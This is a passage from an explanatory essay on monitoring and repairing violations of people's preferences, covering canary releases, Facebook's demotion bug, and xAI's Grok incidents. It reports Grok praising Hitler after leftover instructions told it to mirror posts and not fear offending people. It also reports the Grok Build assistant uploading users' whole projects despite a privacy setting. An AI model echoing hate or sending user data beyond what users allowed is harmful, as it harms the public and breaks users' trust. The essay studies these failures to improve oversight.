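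One of Google's reasons does apply to rights. Each further improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the last, money that could pay for other protections. An operator that sets its target at 100% has no way to tell a bad month from an ordinary one. An operator can reasonably use a 99.9% target to decide when engineers must stop other work, provided it doesn't treat the first 10,000 violations as acceptable. It still owes each affected patient a correction and an explanation. It should also set a target for its response, such as stopping every confirmed violation within an hour.

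A single overall target can hide who bears the failures. In a system with ten million preferences, a 97% target allows 300,000 violations, and the faulty supplier in the example causes only 200,000. If the operator applies the same target to each supplier, the fault is obvious because that supplier scores zero. Google recommends separate objectives for different classes of user, and percentiles instead of averages, because a good average can hide very bad service for a small group.

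A budget also achieves little if nobody enforces it. Murphy has seen teams exceed theirs so badly that they used up the next twenty years' allowance, and writes that engineers do not have a good understanding of what to do then. With opt-outs, the clear answer is to stop sending out data until the fault is fixed. Whoever owns the outcome needs the authority to insist on that.

### Releasing a change in stages

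Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new programs or new settings triggered most of the company's incidents. Google's reliability engineers now assume that every release may contain a bug, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). They therefore give a new version to a small part of the system first, called the *canary* after the birds that warned miners of gas. If the new version performs worse than the old one, they *roll back*, or return to the old version.

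Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail before engineers roll back, instead of the 20% that would fail if every user got the new version at once. That 1% is easy to overlook in a graph of the whole service, so engineers compare the two versions while both are running. Comparing the service before and after a full release is riskier, because something else may have changed in the meantime.

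A canary limits the harm from a faulty version, but many preferences can still be lost. If a new version loses a fifth of the objections it handles, and the canary covers 5% of ten million patients who have objected, it loses 100,000 objections. Rolling back the software does not recall files already sent. The operator should therefore run the new version on planted records and compare its list of objectors with the old version's before releasing any data. The canary must also run long enough, because if files go out once a month, a one-day trial will probably show nothing wrong.

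### Facebook's demotion fault

Staged release offers little protection against a fault that stays dormant for years, as one in Facebook's News Feed did. Facebook *demotes* some posts, ranking them lower without deleting them. These include posts that nearly break its rules and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg explained that people engage more with content that nearly breaks the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Demotion was partly an attempt to follow what people said they wanted instead of what they clicked on.

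In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which draws on a leaked internal report, posts from repeat offenders were getting up to 30% more views worldwide when the system should have been suppressing them. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

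The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" and said up to half of News Feed views were at risk. Meta's spokesman said the company detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". These descriptions are compatible, because half of all views may have passed through a faulty step that changed only a small share of them, and a 30% rise for a limited group of accounts might barely affect the total.

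The engineers noticed the fault through its effect on the total amount of misinformation, which also rises and falls with the news. Checking the demotion step itself would have been more direct. For a sample of posts marked for demotion, a program could compare each post's rank with the rank it would have had without the mark. If the mark doesn't lower a post's rank, something is wrong, regardless of the news. Such a check would probably have raised an alarm in October and shown engineers which step to examine. It would have caught the bug in 2019 only if the sample had included the conditions that triggered it.

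The title of Carpenter (2022) states its conclusion: *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, drew a milder conclusion, telling The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system of that size but asking how anyone outside would know about them. Users could not have noticed this bug themselves, because Facebook does not tell them which posts it has demoted.

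### Grok's unintended instructions

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". Users could see the failure at once because Grok replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X.

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) blames a change to the software around the model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to this software began adding a set of old, discarded instructions to what the model received. To find out which ones mattered, xAI experimented with the text and singled out three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, one to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. The company found that together these led Grok to echo hateful posts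 instead of refusing to. It switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, after about 16 hours.

This may not be the whole cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The company had more interest in blaming leftover code than in blaming instructions it had just chosen.

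Both staff and users noticed the problem. xAI says its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the company removed posts after users complained. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find the fault quickly. The later apology also included thanks to users for their feedback, according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025).

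Several simple checks could have caught the failure sooner. A program could have compared the model's instructions with the approved version before each reply, and it would have found the extra lines on the first reply after the update. xAI already ran end-to-end tests, including tests of Grok's instructions against the kinds of people who use X, but either it did not run them on this update or they missed the effect. A canary release could have limited the bad replies to a small share of users. An alarm for repetition would also have helped, since Grok used one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to US senators in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

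The company was also slow to disable Grok. If staff saw the replies in the morning, they took at least three hours to act. A rule agreed beforehand, such as "switch off public replies if the chatbot praises genocide", would have spared them from deciding whether to shut it down during the incident.

Earlier repairs had not covered this route. In February 2025 an employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI reversed the change when users pointed it out. In May, after another unauthorised change, xAI promised to stop employees from altering Grok's instructions without review and began publishing them. But code added the July text automatically, so readers of the published instructions could not have seen it, and a review of edits to those instructions would not have included it.

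After the July failure, xAI deleted the old text, replayed the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that xAI also promised to publish the new instructions. Replaying the triggering posts is a good habit for any operator, as long as the operator keeps them as tests and runs them on every later change.

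### What monitoring misses

A monitor compares outcomes with recorded preferences, so it cannot detect when an unrecorded preference is violated. Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model". When cereblab turned it off, the assistant still uploaded the whole project, because the setting controlled whether code was used for training, not whether it was stored. Someone who turned it off may well have wanted their code to stay on their own computer. A monitor that checked only whether xAI kept the code out of training could have shown perfect compliance even though the code had been uploaded. To find such gaps, an operator has to ask people what they thought a setting did, including people who never changed it.

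Complaints leave out everyone who doesn't notice a violation, doesn't know where to report it or doesn't expect an answer. Continued use doesn't show that people are content either. Murphy describes an engineering leader at a global brand who had no plan for reliability because its users were so "sticky" that they had no choice but to come back. Patients have even less choice about their health service. An operator should therefore treat a lack of complaints as evidence only where people can easily see what the system has done.

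Much of what AI models do has no agreed correct answer to check against. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, imagine a test that asks how many legs humans have, with "two" as the expected answer. A better model may answer that most people have two but some have one or none, and be marked wrong. Canary releases are also harder to interpret, because a model's behaviour depends on what users ask and may take a long time to judge. Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft checks new models in its Azure service partly by having other models judge the answers and partly by counting employees' thumbs-up. These methods catch outrageous answers but don't measure quality clearly. In a 2024 survey they cite, half of the responding practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in use at all.

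Operators can at least separate clear cases from contested ones. It takes no theory of good conversation to know that xAI's chatbot should not praise Hitler, so an automatic check could cover that. For a contested question, such as whether an answer on immigration is fair, the operator can ask a varied group of people and report how much they disagree, which an average score would hide.

Finally, staff may begin to treat the target as the goal, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Scott calls the result "reliability theater", in which executives impose targets to control their teams, and the teams check the figures only before a presentation, to make sure the graphs look good. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A team can meet a target for violations by preventing them, but also by defining them more narrowly or looking less hard for them. The operator can make this less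 tempting by having a different team plant the tests and by praising people who find violations. Scott suggests looking at what an organisation does when it misses a target. If it usually responds with blame and heroics, adding targets will probably make the problem worse.

### Repairing the damage and telling people

Fixing the code stops a violation but doesn't undo its effects. If data was wrongly released, the operator has to work out whose records were included, find every recipient, ask them to delete the data and check that they did. It can do this only if it has kept a record of what it sent to whom. It should also look for the same fault elsewhere, since another supplier may use the same code.

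People need to know what happened because they have to do some of the repair themselves. The projects that Grok Build uploaded may have contained passwords and keys to other services. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses a newer name for xAI, explains that developers may need to replace these passwords and keys, because deleting the uploaded copies does not remove the risk that someone has seen them.

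A useful notice covers what the operator did, when, with which data, who received it and what the reader can do now. The company's response did not meet this standard. Musk promised that all the uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted", but Axios found it was still unclear how many users were affected, how long the company had stored their data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could confirm the deletion.

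### Appeals, compensation, reconfirmation and audit

An *appeal* lets a person ask someone with the authority to correct a result to review it. Appeals can work quickly when people can see the fault, as xAI's reversal in February 2025 shows, but they do much less when people can't. Grok's public failure lasted 16 hours, Facebook's hidden one lasted about five months, and the NHS lost objections for more than three years. These cases differ in many other ways, so they are only suggestive, but they are a reason to show people what the system has recorded about them and how it has used their data, so that they have something to appeal against.

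A successful appeal corrects one case, and it helps other people only if the operator looks for a pattern. If a supplier loses the preferences of 200,000 people and one in a thousand of them appeals, the operator receives 200 appeals. A clerk who handles them one at a time may settle them all without discovering that the same supplier caused every failure.

*Compensation* gives something back to the people harmed and can give the operator a reason to prevent further harm. Google's contracts with business customers include penalties for missed targets, but users of its free search engine have no such contracts. If the payment is small, though, an operator may treat it as the price of continuing the violations. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. If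 an operator pays £20 for each of 10,000 violations a year, and fixing the cause would cost £1 million, then paying is cheaper for the first five years. An order to fix the fault avoids this problem. California's settlements over ignored opt-out signals combined payments with a duty to fix the fault, so we can't tell from them how much the money alone achieved.

*Reconfirming* old preferences means asking people whether they still hold them. This can reveal both changes of mind and lost preferences, but an operator that writes only to the people in its register will miss anyone whose objection has disappeared. Writing to a random sample of all patients with the words "our records show no objection from you" would reach some of them. The operator also has to decide how to treat people who do not reply. Entries on the US Do Not Call Registry, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, expired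 after five years until Congress made them permanent. Keeping a refusal in force is the safer rule, because ignoring a letter does not mean that someone has changed their mind.

The evidence is best for *independent audit*, in which someone outside the operator tests the outcome. California's investigators sent opt-out signals to websites and used the results to win changes. After cereblab published the Grok Build test, the uploads stopped within days, apparently because the company changed something on its servers. The company also switched off data retention by default and published the assistant's source code. It already knew what its software sent, so the public evidence seems to have prompted these changes, although one case cannot rule out other causes.

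Auditors depend on access. cereblab could record the traffic because it left cereblab's own computer, but nobody outside Facebook could have tested the demotion step that way. Published code helps only partly. Willison (2026) counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build's code, which was released all at once with no history of how it had developed. A company that can stop uploads from its own servers can presumably restart them from there, so audits have to be repeated. When the company behind Grok Build added a privacy option, cereblab tested that too and found that it controlled how long the company kept the data but did not stop the assistant from sending it.
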